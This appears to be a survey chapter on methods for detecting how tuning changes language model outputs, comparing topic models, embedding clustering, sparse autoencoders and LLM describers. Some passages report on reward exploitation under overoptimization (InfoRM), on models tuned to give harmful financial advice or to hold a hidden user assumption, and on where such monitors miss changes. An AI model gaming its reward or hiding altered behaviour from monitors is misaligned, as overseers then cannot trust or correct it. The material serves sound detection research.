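Topics are more informative when the prompt doesn't set the subject. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave language models minimal prompts of this kind. GPT-OSS wrote about programming in 27.1% of its outputs and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama's most frequent category was literature, at 9.1%, while DeepSeek often produced religious texts.

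Tuning can narrow the range of subjects a model chooses when the prompt is the same. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares a base model with an instruction-tuned one on eight prompts such as "Think of a food", with 50 responses per prompt from each model. On every prompt, the tuned model's responses were much more concentrated on a few choices. Counting the answers is enough to detect this. A topic model becomes useful for longer texts, where the researcher cannot list the possible subjects beforehand.

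A model's strong preference for one theme may be common to many models rather than specific to its tuning. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models each write 20 texts on any subject, and used a language model to label the texts. The mix of essays, fiction and poems varied between models, but their texts tended towards the same abstract keywords. Only a comparison with the base model can show whether the tuning under study added to such a tendency.

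A researcher can look for drift towards one theme by comparing checkpoints, as with stock phrases. Each checkpoint is given open prompts, and the training step is used as a covariate. Roberts and colleagues used the date as a covariate in the same way, letting each topic's share vary smoothly through 2008. A topic about the vice-presidential candidates peaked when John McCain chose Sarah Palin as his running mate.

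A model can use more varied words without covering more varied subjects. France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, compared 173 students' associations with five American cities with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose a high temperature at which Gemini's vocabulary was about as diverse as the students', then fitted nine topics to each set. Many themes overlapped, but casinos featured in several of the students' topics and none of Gemini's, while only Gemini had a topic about Nashville's hot chicken. Much of Gemini's variety came from compounds such as "gumboscented", which lost their hyphens when France and Albinsson removed punctuation. The topic model also could not recognize synonyms, so it put "pricey" and "walletemptying" in one of Gemini's topics and "expensive" and "walletdraining" in another.

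France and Albinsson fitted a separate topic model to each set, so the topics do not match one to one, and a difference between them could partly reflect how each model happened to divide the words. Fitting one model to both sets, with the source as a covariate, would have allowed a direct test.

### Why topics are hard to interpret

A topic model can predict text well and still have topics that make little sense to people. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested this by showing people a topic's five most probable words and one intruder from another topic. If the five words belong together, the intruder is easy to find. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder.

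Chang and colleagues fitted LDA and two related models to newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Models that were better at predicting unseen articles often had topics that people found harder to interpret. The correlated topic model generally had the best predictions and the topics that people found hardest to interpret. This is relevant to the structural topic model, which is a correlated topic model when it has no covariates.

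Tests with people are slow, so researchers turned to automatic coherence scores. The most common is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which for two words *u* and *v* is

log[P(*u*, *v*)/(P(*u*)P(*v*))] / (−log P(*u*, *v*)),

where P(*u*, *v*) is the probability that both occur close together, often within ten words, in a reference collection such as Wikipedia. It is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they occur only together. A topic's score combines all pairs of its top words.

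Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, compared NPMI with human judgments of LDA and two newer neural models. One of the neural models clearly had the highest NPMI. People found intruders more easily in that model's topics but gave LDA's topics higher ratings. In simulated comparisons, 31–48% of the significant differences in NPMI had no matching difference in the human scores. None of the 40 papers on neural topic models that Hoyle and colleagues reviewed had checked coherence with people.

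Human judgments of word lists also have limits. Only 23% of people found the intruder in a topic with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", though the topic makes sense to anyone who knows that the newspaper printed property listings. A topic made up of a chatbot's stock phrases could look just as random. Roberts and colleagues therefore advise reading both a topic's word list and the texts where the topic is most prominent.

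The topics also depend on the researcher's settings. Roberts and colleagues say that there is no right number of topics for a given collection, and that the algorithm can reach different solutions from different starting values. Their software's default starting point does not depend on the random seed, so its results are repeatable, but another reasonable starting point could still give different topics. If tuning moved a model from grilling recipes to baking recipes, a fit with a single cooking topic would show no change, while a fit with separate topics would show grilling fall and baking rise. A researcher should repeat the test with several numbers of topics and several random starts, and give little weight to a shift that appears in only one fit.

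## Clustering outputs by embedding, and why the clusters mislead

Topic models treat "pricey" and "expensive" as unrelated words, but embeddings give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors even if they share no words. A researcher can embed all the responses from a base model and a tuned model, cluster the vectors, and look for clusters that contain mostly tuned responses. This is quick, but the clusters usually follow the subjects of the prompts, which are the same for both models. The result still looks convincing, especially once a language model has named each cluster.

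### Embedding the responses and reducing dimensions

*BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) describes a widely used version of the method. It embeds each text, normally reduces the number of dimensions, clusters the embeddings, and then picks out words that characterize each cluster.

Each response gets one embedding vector, which may have a thousand or more numbers. Schneider (2024), in *Topic Modeling with Fine-tuning LLMs and Bag of Sentences*, objects to using one vector per document because a document can change topic partway through. Similarly, if tuning adds a closing sentence to a 400-word answer, the answer's vector may hardly change. Schneider embeds short groups of sentences instead. This would make the added sentence easier to find, but groups from the same response are not independent evidence.

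Researchers usually reduce dimensions because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. *The Sustainable Development Goals and Aerospace Engineering* (2022) explains that, with many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is almost as far away as its farthest. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the dimensions by keeping only the few directions in which the vectors vary most.

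PCA can discard what tuning changed. Suppose tuning moves every response by a distance of 1 in a direction in which responses otherwise hardly vary. With equal numbers of responses from both models, the shift adds a variance of 0.25. Directions in which the responses vary more than that because of their subject matter rank higher, so PCA may drop the shift even though a classifier could use it to separate the models almost perfectly. There may also be no clear number of components to keep. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which re-examines evidence that language models give similar answers to open-ended prompts, reports that the variance fell smoothly over hundreds of components for all 12 topics it studied.

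UMAP is a non-linear alternative. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in a few dimensions so that linked points lie close together and others lie further apart. This preserves neighbourhoods better than overall distances, and it can create gaps absent from the original data. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The project drew criticism for a UMAP plot that coloured people by self-reported race, because the apparently well-defined clusters were an artefact of UMAP.

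Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) notes that UMAP and the older method t-SNE tend to separate existing clusters rather well. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites experiments by Chari and Pachter on single-cell data, in which both methods often misrepresented neighbourhoods and clusters. These findings are compatible, since a method that separates real clusters can also split a continuous spread. If a tuned model's answers range gradually from neutral to very warm, UMAP could split them into a "neutral" cluster and a "warm" one. Clustering again without UMAP shows whether the split depends on it.

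### Finding the clusters

The simplest clustering algorithm is *k-means*. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every response ends up in a cluster, however poorly it fits. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) rejected k-means for chatbot conversations partly for this reason.

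HDBSCAN, the usual choice in BERTopic, looks for dense regions and does not need the number of clusters in advance. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026) sets out the steps. For each point *i*, the algorithm finds the core distance *c*ᵢ, which is the distance to the point's *m*-th nearest neighbour and is small in crowded regions. It then replaces the distance *d*(*i*, *j*) between two points with

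max(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ, *d*(*i*, *j*)).

Two texts that are 0.2 apart count as 0.5 apart if one of them has a core distance of 0.5, so points in sparse regions move away from the rest. HDBSCAN then joins all the points into a tree with the smallest possible total distance. It cuts the tree's links from longest to shortest and keeps as clusters the pieces that hold together over a wide range of distances. The remaining points are outliers and belong to no cluster.

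The number of clusters still depends on the settings, mainly *m* and the minimum cluster size. With its main settings, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* found between 6 and 17 clusters per topic. Across 11,760 combinations of topic and settings, 11% gave two clusters or fewer, mostly when the minimum size was large. The data are therefore fairly good evidence for more than two groups, but not for any exact number.

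The share of outliers varies even more. BERTopic left out 18.8% of documents on average in the benchmarks of *TriTopic* (2026), which warns of "survivorship bias" in the clusters that remain. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, HDBSCAN left out 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts. In *The Impact of COVID-19 on Twitter Ego Networks* (2025), the best configuration still left out about 73% of the tweets.

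Outliers can distort a comparison if one model has more of them. Suppose each model wrote 1,000 responses, and HDBSCAN discards 400 from the base model as outliers but only 200 from the tuned model, whose answers are more uniform. The tuned model then accounts for 57% of the clustered responses, so the average cluster contains more of its responses even if neither model prefers any subject. The discarded responses may also include the strangest results of tuning. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* moved every outlier to the nearest topic, which keeps every text but adds poorly fitting ones to the clusters. It is safer to report each model's share of outliers and read a sample of them.

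### Naming the clusters

BERTopic names clusters with a version of TF-IDF that treats all the texts in a cluster as one long document. As *Discovering Mental Health Research Topics with Topic Modeling* (2023) explains, it replaces the inverse document frequency with a measure based on clusters. The weight of word *t* in cluster *c* is

tf(*t*, *c*) × log(1 + *A*/*f*(*t*)),

where tf(*t*, *c*) is the word's frequency in the cluster, *f*(*t*) is its frequency in all clusters together, and *A* is the average number of words per cluster. If *A* is 10,000, a word with 100 uses overall has a multiplier of 4.6, while "the", with 50,000 uses, has one of 0.18.

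The formula favours words about a text's topic. A cluster of unusually apologetic answers about cooking might be named "oven, butter, flour", because "I", "sorry" and "but" are common in other clusters too. Many researchers now give sample texts to a language model and ask it to name the cluster instead. The model can recognize an apologetic tone, but it can also name a cluster whose members have nothing meaningful in common.

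### Why the clusters follow the prompts

The main weakness is the embeddings. *StyleDistance* (2024) points out that developers usually train them to place texts with similar meanings close together. Two answers about roast chicken, one blunt and one flattering, will normally be closer to each other than either is to an answer about tax. The responses therefore form a chicken cluster and a tax cluster, and each model contributes half of both. A researcher who sees this even split might conclude that tuning changed nothing.

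Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether clustering could find differences in reasoning style among 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They compared an ordinary embedding, an embedding from a model instructed to represent the text for clustering by "step by step reasoning style", and an embedding that used features from a sparse autoencoder.

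To measure how well each cluster's description fitted, they had a language model assign every solution to a cluster using only the descriptions. A cluster's accuracy is the share of its original members that the model put back in it. With three clusters, random guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.333.

| Embedding | Cluster descriptions, shortened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Time, distance and speed | 0.417 |
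| | Costs, purchases and change | 0.938 |
| | Counting objects | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Time and duration | 0.515 |
| | Financial problems | 0.978 |
| | Counting physical objects | 0.879 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses words like "First" and "Then" | 0.753 |
| | Uses connectors like "so" and "since" | 0.548 |
| | Solves the problem directly | 0.731 |

The instruction had almost no effect, and both embeddings sorted the solutions by what the problem was about. Their clusters also had the highest accuracies, because a problem about money is easy to recognize. A high accuracy shows that the description fits the cluster, but the cluster may still be unrelated to the property under study.

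Jiang and colleagues also measured how much tighter each cluster was in the ordinary embedding space than a random group of solutions. The ordinary clusters were 16 to 46 standard deviations tighter, while the clusters by reasoning style were only 2 to 4. The embeddings therefore carried some information about reasoning style, but it was much too weak for a clustering algorithm to group solutions by style instead of subject matter.

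In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues generated 960 news paragraphs with known groupings, varying independently in topic, sentiment, writing style, and whether they focused on the past, present or future. Clustering with ordinary or instructed embeddings again grouped the paragraphs by topic, whichever property the researchers wanted. Clusters based on sparse autoencoder features, filtered for each property in turn, matched the known groupings more closely for all four properties.

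The same bias appeared in searches for texts with a given property. Given a query for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary embedding returned a text about a model's context memory getting corrupted, while the sparse autoencoder returned a text that kept repeating the French phrase "de la peur". A study of tuning needs to find texts like the second, which is an example of a malfunction rather than a discussion of one.

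General embeddings still contain some information about style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model to identify chatbots, but their classifier had labels to show which differences mattered, and clustering has none. Style can even obscure the subject matter. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, warn that embeddings of posts from online mental-health communities may separate cleanly by jargon and style without reflecting which conditions share symptoms. Their embeddings did partly reflect shared symptoms, but the researchers needed an expert reference and controls for style to show this.

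### Clustering with sparse autoencoder features

Jiang and colleagues' alternative gives each dimension of the embedding a name. They feed a text to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which need not be the model that wrote it. For each token, the sparse autoencoder converts the reader's internal activations **x** into a longer vector

**a** = σ(W**x** + **b**),

where σ here is an activation function, and W and **b** are learned. Training rewards the network for reconstructing **x** from **a** while keeping most entries of **a** inactive. Each entry then tends to respond to one recognizable feature, such as mentions of dogs. A language model labels the feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that do not.

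A text's embedding records each feature's highest activation on any token. This helps with the closing-sentence problem, since one strong activation marks the feature as present. For clustering, Jiang and colleagues reduce each feature to present or absent and keep only the features whose labels resemble a chosen phrase. For GSM8K, they kept the 500 closest to "step by step reasoning". The similarity of two texts is the number of these features they share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. A standard algorithm then groups the texts by similarity.

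Filtering requires the researcher to name a property in advance, which defeats part of the purpose of clustering. Without a filter, clustering on the features grouped film descriptions by their opening words, such as "A" or "The story of". But on a large set of chatbot responses, some clusters reflected subjects such as capital cities and poetry, so using all the features does not reliably remove the influence of the prompts.

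The method also failed on tweets labelled by sentiment or emotion, although it had separated sentiment in the artificial news paragraphs. Ordinary embeddings failed too, and Jiang and colleagues could not find a filter that recovered the labels. They suggest the features may be unevenly distributed. If a sparse autoencoder has many features for sadness and few for surprise, clustering may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise.

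For search, the results were better but still mixed. Jiang and colleagues compared methods on six collections of 10,000 texts, using a score that reaches 1 when every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one. On chatbot responses, the sparse autoencoder scored 0.418, and ordinary embeddings combined with example phrases from a language model scored 0.373. On users' prompts, the ordinary embeddings did better, scoring 0.412 to the autoencoder's 0.361. Combining the two rankings gave 0.476 on responses and 0.470 on prompts, so each method found texts that the other missed.

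The results can only include features that the sparse autoencoder learned. Of the 65,536 features, 61,521 had labels, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that the rest are missing because Goodfire, which built the autoencoder, removed many features for harmful content. If so, a shift towards harmful answers could be harder to see. The method also takes more compute than ordinary embeddings because it needs a 70-billion-parameter model to process the texts, and the version they used could process only about 2,000 tokens of each text.

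### False coherence

*False coherence* occurs when a cluster has a clear, plausible name but its members do not share the property the name describes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how this can happen. Texts may fall into one cluster because they share some words, and a language model may then give the cluster a fluent name. A judge that sees the same texts may approve the name, even though no person would have recognized the concept.

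A judge that sees a cluster's name and members together may approve a name that would fit other clusters equally well. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), for example, a language model reads a cluster's summary and some of its texts, and discards the cluster if the texts do not support the summary. That should remove obvious failures, but a vague summary such as "detailed and helpful answers" would fit almost any group of chatbot responses. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) makes a similar point about names that suit a cluster but are too vague to identify it.

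A stricter check is whether a judge can match texts to clusters using only the cluster names. The researcher keeps some texts out of the naming step, gives the judge the full list of names, and has it assign each of these texts to one cluster. *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) treats this as a communication problem in which one model encodes a cluster as a name and another decodes it. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), a judge chose the correct cluster out of 64 for 56% of held-out texts. Guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, so the names were clearly informative but often not enough to identify the cluster.

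An average score can hide useless cluster names. When Jiang and colleagues sorted chatbot responses into 50 clusters, only 3.4% of the texts in the cluster named "Defining 'Machine Learning'" were assigned to that name, little more than the 2% expected from guessing. For a cluster of answers in which the assistant was confused and asked for clarification, the figure was 98.7%. The members of a low-scoring cluster may still have something in common, because their texts can be assigned to another cluster with a similar name. A high figure can also mislead, because a very broad name may fit texts from other clusters as well as its own. Researchers should therefore also report what share of the texts assigned to each name came from that cluster.

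An intruder test, like the one for topic models, checks a cluster without using its name. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to identify which of five sentences came from another cluster. It succeeded 94.6% of the time when the other four were typical members of their cluster and the intruder came from a random cluster, but 72.4% of the time when the four were random members and the intruder came from the nearest cluster. The harder version is more informative because tuning will often produce clusters that differ only slightly.

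### Stability and model shares

A cluster should also persist when the random seed changes. To check this, the researcher reruns UMAP and the clustering, then counts how often pairs of texts grouped together in one run are grouped together in the next. One run can easily differ from the others. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) ran BERTopic six times on 270,929 Reddit documents, requesting from 10 to 15 topics. Five runs found the same 6 clusters and 3,956 outliers, while the run that requested 12 topics found 12 clusters and 14,015 outliers.

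A result must be stable to be trusted, but stability alone is not enough. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* found that some projections are extremely stable while overfitting noise. A better control, as with a classifier, is to run the whole pipeline on two samples from the base model, which shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

A permutation test then checks whether the real difference in shares is larger than chance would produce. For each prompt, the researcher randomly swaps or keeps the labels "base" and "tuned", then recomputes every cluster's shares and records the largest difference. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which the largest difference was at least as large as the real one. Using the largest difference accounts for the fact that many clusters are compared at once. The clusters can stay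 fixed because the clustering algorithm never used the labels.

For a single cluster, with one response per model to each prompt, this is the same comparison as McNemar's test. If a cluster contains 70 tuned responses and 30 base ones, and 25 prompts have both their responses in it, the test compares only the remaining 45 tuned responses with the remaining 5 base ones.

These tests cannot fix clusters that group outputs by the topic of the prompt. Clusters about chicken and tax can be stable, accurately named and evenly split between the two models' outputs even when tuning has changed every answer.

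### Clustering the differences

With paired outputs, a researcher can subtract the base response's embedding from the tuned response's embedding and cluster the differences. Most of the subject matter should cancel because both responses address the same prompt.

In an invented example, each embedding has three numbers, which measure how much a response is about cooking, how much it praises the user and how many warnings it gives. Tuning has added praise to some responses and warnings to others.

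| Prompt | Base | Tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roast a chicken | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Bake bread | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Make soup | (9, 0, 1) | (9, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| File a tax return | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Claim a deduction | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Pay a tax bill late | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

K-means with two clusters divides the twelve responses into cooking and tax. Each cluster has three base responses and three tuned ones, so base and tuned responses are split between the clusters in the same proportions. Clustering the six differences between paired responses puts chicken, soup and the deduction in one group, and bread, the tax return and the late bill in the other. Reading the pairs then reveals the added praise in one group and the added warnings in the other.

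If tuning had no effect, each difference would be as likely to point in the opposite direction. A researcher can flip the signs at random and compare the length of the resulting average difference with that of the real one. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, 4 give an average as long as the real one, for a p-value of 6%. Six prompts are too few, but with twelve and the same pattern of differences, the p-value would be 0.1%.

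Real embeddings do not have a separate number for praise, and subtracting one embedding from another removes the subject only partly. The same added warning may move the embeddings of an answer about medicine and an answer about cooking in different directions. Responses also vary randomly. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces this variation, and the differences between two sets of base responses show how much is left. If tuning changed every answer in the same way, the differences form a single cluster, and their average describes the change.

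Subtraction also cannot recover anything that the embedding left out. If a switch from prose to bullet points hardly changes the embedding, it will hardly show up in the difference either, and a style count would be the better tool.

### Style embeddings and written descriptions

Another remedy is to use an embedding designed for style. One way to train it is to have it recognize whether two texts have the same author. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that authors often return to the same topics, so such an embedding can learn the topics instead. They reduced the problem by controlling for the conversation that the texts came from. *StyleDistance* made embeddings less dependent on content by training them on texts that a language model wrote with the same content in different styles.

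*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) found that one set of style embeddings still contained a large amount of information about content. It also discusses the harder problem of where to draw the line between style and content. If content is what a text is about and style is everything else, sentiment counts as content, because changing it changes what the text says. By the same reasoning, flattery is partly content. A perfect style embedding might then detect exclamation marks but miss that a model now agrees with everything the user says.

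A third option is to have a language model describe the difference between each pair of responses and then cluster the descriptions. Ordinary embeddings are useful here because they focus on meaning, and "The tuned answer praises the user's question" means the same thing whether the question was about soup or tax. Jiang and colleagues used a version of this method as a baseline. They embedded the descriptions, grouped them into ten clusters with k-means, and had a language model name each cluster from the five descriptions nearest its centre.

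The cluster names overlapped heavily. In a comparison of a model's answers to programming problems with and without a notice that it was being evaluated, several clusters had names about structured, step-by-step or detailed explanations. The method removes the subjects of the prompts, but the clusters then depend on the describer's wording. If the describer uses the same stock phrases for many different changes, those changes end up together. The method also takes more compute than clustering the outputs directly, because a language model has to read every pair.

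### InfoRM: outliers in a reward model's latent space

Clustering can also use the internal vectors of a reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model to compress its input into a latent vector that keeps information about human preferences and discards the rest. The training objective is to maximize

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y),

where X is the input, S is the latent vector, Y is the human preference, and β sets the strength of the compression. I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another.

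When a policy overoptimized a standard reward model, many of its responses appeared as outliers in InfoRM's latent space. Miao and colleagues measured this with the Cluster Separation Index. They clustered the tuned model's responses with DBSCAN, a predecessor of HDBSCAN, and found the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting model. The index multiplies each distance by the number of responses in the cluster and adds the results. If 900 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.1 and 100 form another at a distance of 5, the index is 90 + 500 = 590, so the smaller cluster contributes most of it. In one run, the index rose suddenly between steps 600 and 700, when the outliers appeared.

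A successor replaces the clusters with a statistical test. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compute each response's Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's responses,

D = √((**s** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**s** − **μ**)),

where **s** is the response's latent vector, and **μ** and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors. The distance is large for a shift in a direction in which those vectors hardly vary, which is the kind of shift that PCA tends to discard. If the starting model's vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-square distribution, and this gives a p-value for each response. The new measure is the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01, so an unchanged model should score about 1%. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the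 reward consistently appeared as outliers.

The outliers show that the outputs have changed, but not how. In both studies GPT-4 described the change, following instructions to look for known faults such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition, so it could have labeled an unfamiliar kind of exploitation as normal. The method also depends on InfoRM's compressed latent space, because outliers in a standard reward model's space were only weakly related to overoptimized responses. A team that uses another reward model could train InfoRM just to monitor its runs, then compare the outliers with the other responses using word ratios and style counts to find what is unusual about them.

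## Language-model describers compared with the cheap methods

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that word ratios and topic models typically produce word lists that someone still has to interpret. A describer instead produces sentences, such as "the tuned model gives shorter answers", which are easier to understand. But a language model can also write a plausible sentence about a difference that does not exist, so systems built around describers use a judge to check each sentence. Some researchers have also confirmed the results with simple counts.

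### How a describer works

Most of these systems follow three steps:

1. *Propose.* A language model reads a small batch of outputs, often both models' responses to a single prompt, and lists the differences.
2. *Merge.* The system combines differences that mean the same thing, such as "uses bullet points" and "prefers lists". It can ask a language model for a summary, or embed the descriptions and cluster them.
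3. *Check.* A judge compares each merged description with pairs of responses and picks the response that fits it better, without knowing which model wrote which. These pairs should come from new prompts, because the describer chose its sentences to fit the old ones.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues built an early system that proposed and checked descriptions of how two sets of texts differ, presented in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022). GPT-3's input limit allowed only five texts from each set at a time, so they ran it on many different samples and collected 60 candidate descriptions. Another language model tested each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the system kept the five that best separated the two sets.

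They then tested the system on 54 pairs of text sets that people had already described, and counted a success if any of its five descriptions was close to a human one. A version without the check succeeded on 4 pairs (7%). Adding the check raised this to 17 (31%), fine-tuning the model that proposed descriptions raised it to 33 (61%), and using a larger model raised it to 41 (76%).

Some of the system's descriptions were better than the human ones. Several research groups had used one dataset to study subjective and objective writing, but the system correctly described its two halves as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries. In another dataset, it correctly reported that spam messages contained more hyperlinks, but Zhong and colleagues found that their checking model was worse at recognizing a hyperlink than a simple rule would be.

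### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted this approach to paired outputs. GPT-4o reads the responses to five prompts at a time and proposes scales, such as one from formal to friendly. Two judge models then compare the responses on each scale, reading every pair in both orders because judges can favour a response for its position. The system drops a scale if the judges hardly agree or if the two models being compared hardly differ on it. It then looks for new scales in the pairs whose responses the existing scales don't distinguish.

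The main test compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses. Ten scales, found by searching these responses for differences, identified Llama's response 80% of the time and predicted the user's vote 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A fixed list of ten common differences between language models was less accurate at identifying Llama's response (72%) but equally accurate at predicting votes (61%). The search therefore helped to tell the models apart but did not improve vote prediction.

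Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's results with ten findings from an earlier study, which had asked 200 annotators how GPT-3.5's answers differed from human ones. VibeCheck recovered eight of the findings but missed that GPT-3.5 may invent facts and that it keeps strictly to the question while people digress. Missing invented facts would be a serious weakness in a study of overoptimization, because a reward model may give high scores to confident falsehoods. VibeCheck can also produce different scales when it is run again.

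### Three comparisons on ordinary prompts

Kempf and colleagues made the first direct comparison between a describer and a method based on sparse autoencoder features, using only the models' outputs. Their describer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the differences between two models' responses to each of 1,000 WildChat prompts. In these descriptions, they replaced "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" would fall into the same cluster. They embedded and clustered the descriptions with PCA, UMAP and HDBSCAN. Gemini summarized each cluster in a sentence, and they dropped clusters in which fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to the same model.

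The rival method, adapted from Jiang and colleagues, finds features that are active more often in one model's responses and has a language model turn them into sentences. Kempf and colleagues tested both methods on three pairs of models:

- Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after tuning on risky financial advice.
- Gemma-2-9b-it, before and after tuning to assume that the user is a woman.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in its stable version and a later preview.

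The sentences were checked on 500 new prompts, and three language models rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how general it was. The results also include the share of sentences that the judge accepted on the original data.

### Why frequency and accuracy need separate numbers

For each sentence and pair of responses, the judge picks one of the models or neither. Kempf and colleagues define *frequency*, *f*, as the share of pairs for which it picks a model. *Accuracy*, acc, is the share of those picks that match the model named in the sentence. Earlier work relied on a single score similar to

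*f* × (2 × acc − 1),

which equals the share of pairs with a correct pick minus the share with a wrong one. This score can be the same for very different sentences. The table applies an example from their paper to 500 pairs and adds McNemar's statistic.

| | Correct picks | Wrong picks | *f* | acc | Single score | McNemar's χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but reliable difference | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 50 |
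| Common but weak difference | 275 | 225 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 5 |

The rare difference could be dangerous advice that only the tuned model gives, while the common one could be a slight tendency towards a friendlier tone. A χ² of 5 is significant for a single test but would not remain significant after a strict correction for forty sentences, whereas a χ² of 50 easily would.

### What the describer found, and what counting added

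For the Qwen model, both methods found the harmful advice. The describer's sentence about unethical or dangerous advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The sparse autoencoder method produced a broader sentence about harmful or counter-intuitive advice, with an accuracy of 96.5% and a frequency of 17.2%. Frequency therefore depends on a sentence's wording as well as the model's behaviour.

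Only the language-model describer, and not the sparse autoencoder method, detected that tuning had shortened the Qwen model's answers from an average of 495.8 tokens to 68.1. But counting words would have revealed the change immediately, with almost no computation.

The describer also reported that the tuned Qwen model often made up information, with an accuracy of 71.3% and a frequency of 39.1%. This result is less certain than it looks, because Kempf and colleagues instructed the judge to use only the texts provided. The judge could therefore notice a detail that contradicted the prompt, but it could not properly check a claim about history or medicine.

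For Gemini, both methods reported that the preview used more tables. The judge found this difference in 11.4% of the new pairs, close to the 13.2 percentage point rise in the share of responses with tables, as measured by pattern matching. The share of responses with LaTeX equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The sparse autoencoder method reported the extra mathematical notation directly, but the describer only implied it by saying that the stable version lacked advanced formatting.

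Differences between the two Gemini versions were generally harder to describe reliably. The describer averaged 63.4% accuracy and the sparse autoencoder method averaged 72.3%, compared with more than 87% for both methods on the Qwen and Gemma pairs. A sentence about clear formatting and headings applied to 87.4% of the pairs but was correct for only 70.0% of them. Counting headings, lists and tables separately would show which kind of formatting had changed.

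The describer and the sparse autoencoder method had similar accuracy and frequency overall, but the describer's sentences were more general. Their generality ratings averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 across the three comparisons, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the sparse autoencoder method. In the Gemini comparison, for example, the describer wrote that the preview used tables to organize information, while the sparse autoencoder method named the characters that make up a table. A researcher needs the more specific version to write a counting rule.

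### A difference that the outputs hardly showed

Neither method found the Gemma model's assumption that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this assumption when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but they found that only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it. They sampled 200 responses per model to each of these prompts, and a judge found the assumption in fewer than 7% of responses from either model. The original model's rate was, if anything, slightly higher. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave a similar result.

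The judge was also inconsistent. Two responses about packing for Morocco used the phrase "especially for women" in nearly identical advice on modest clothing, but the judge decided that only one assumed a female user. Counting the phrase would treat both responses the same way, but would not establish whether the phrase reveals an assumption about the user. A researcher needs different prompts to find an assumption that appears this rarely.

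### Looking for differences token by token

Kempf and colleagues also tried using the models' probabilities to find differences. They fed both models the same response and scored each position by the KL divergence between the models' next-token predictions, divided by the sum of the predictions' entropies. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, so the score is highest where both models are confident but disagree. At each high-scoring position, they sampled 20 short continuations from each model and asked a language model to describe the differences.

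Most of the differences were in formatting. In a mathematics answer, one Gemini version always started an equation with two dollar signs and the other with one. In a list of anniversary messages, one used headers and the other used bold text.

Comparing probabilities can reveal more than formatting. Diff Mining, Kocher and colleagues' method, combined small changes at 30,000 positions and found the subjects that models had been tuned on. Looking only at the sharpest disagreements favours choices between two fixed conventions, such as one dollar sign or two. It could miss a slight but widespread preference for flattery, which might never produce a high score at any one position.

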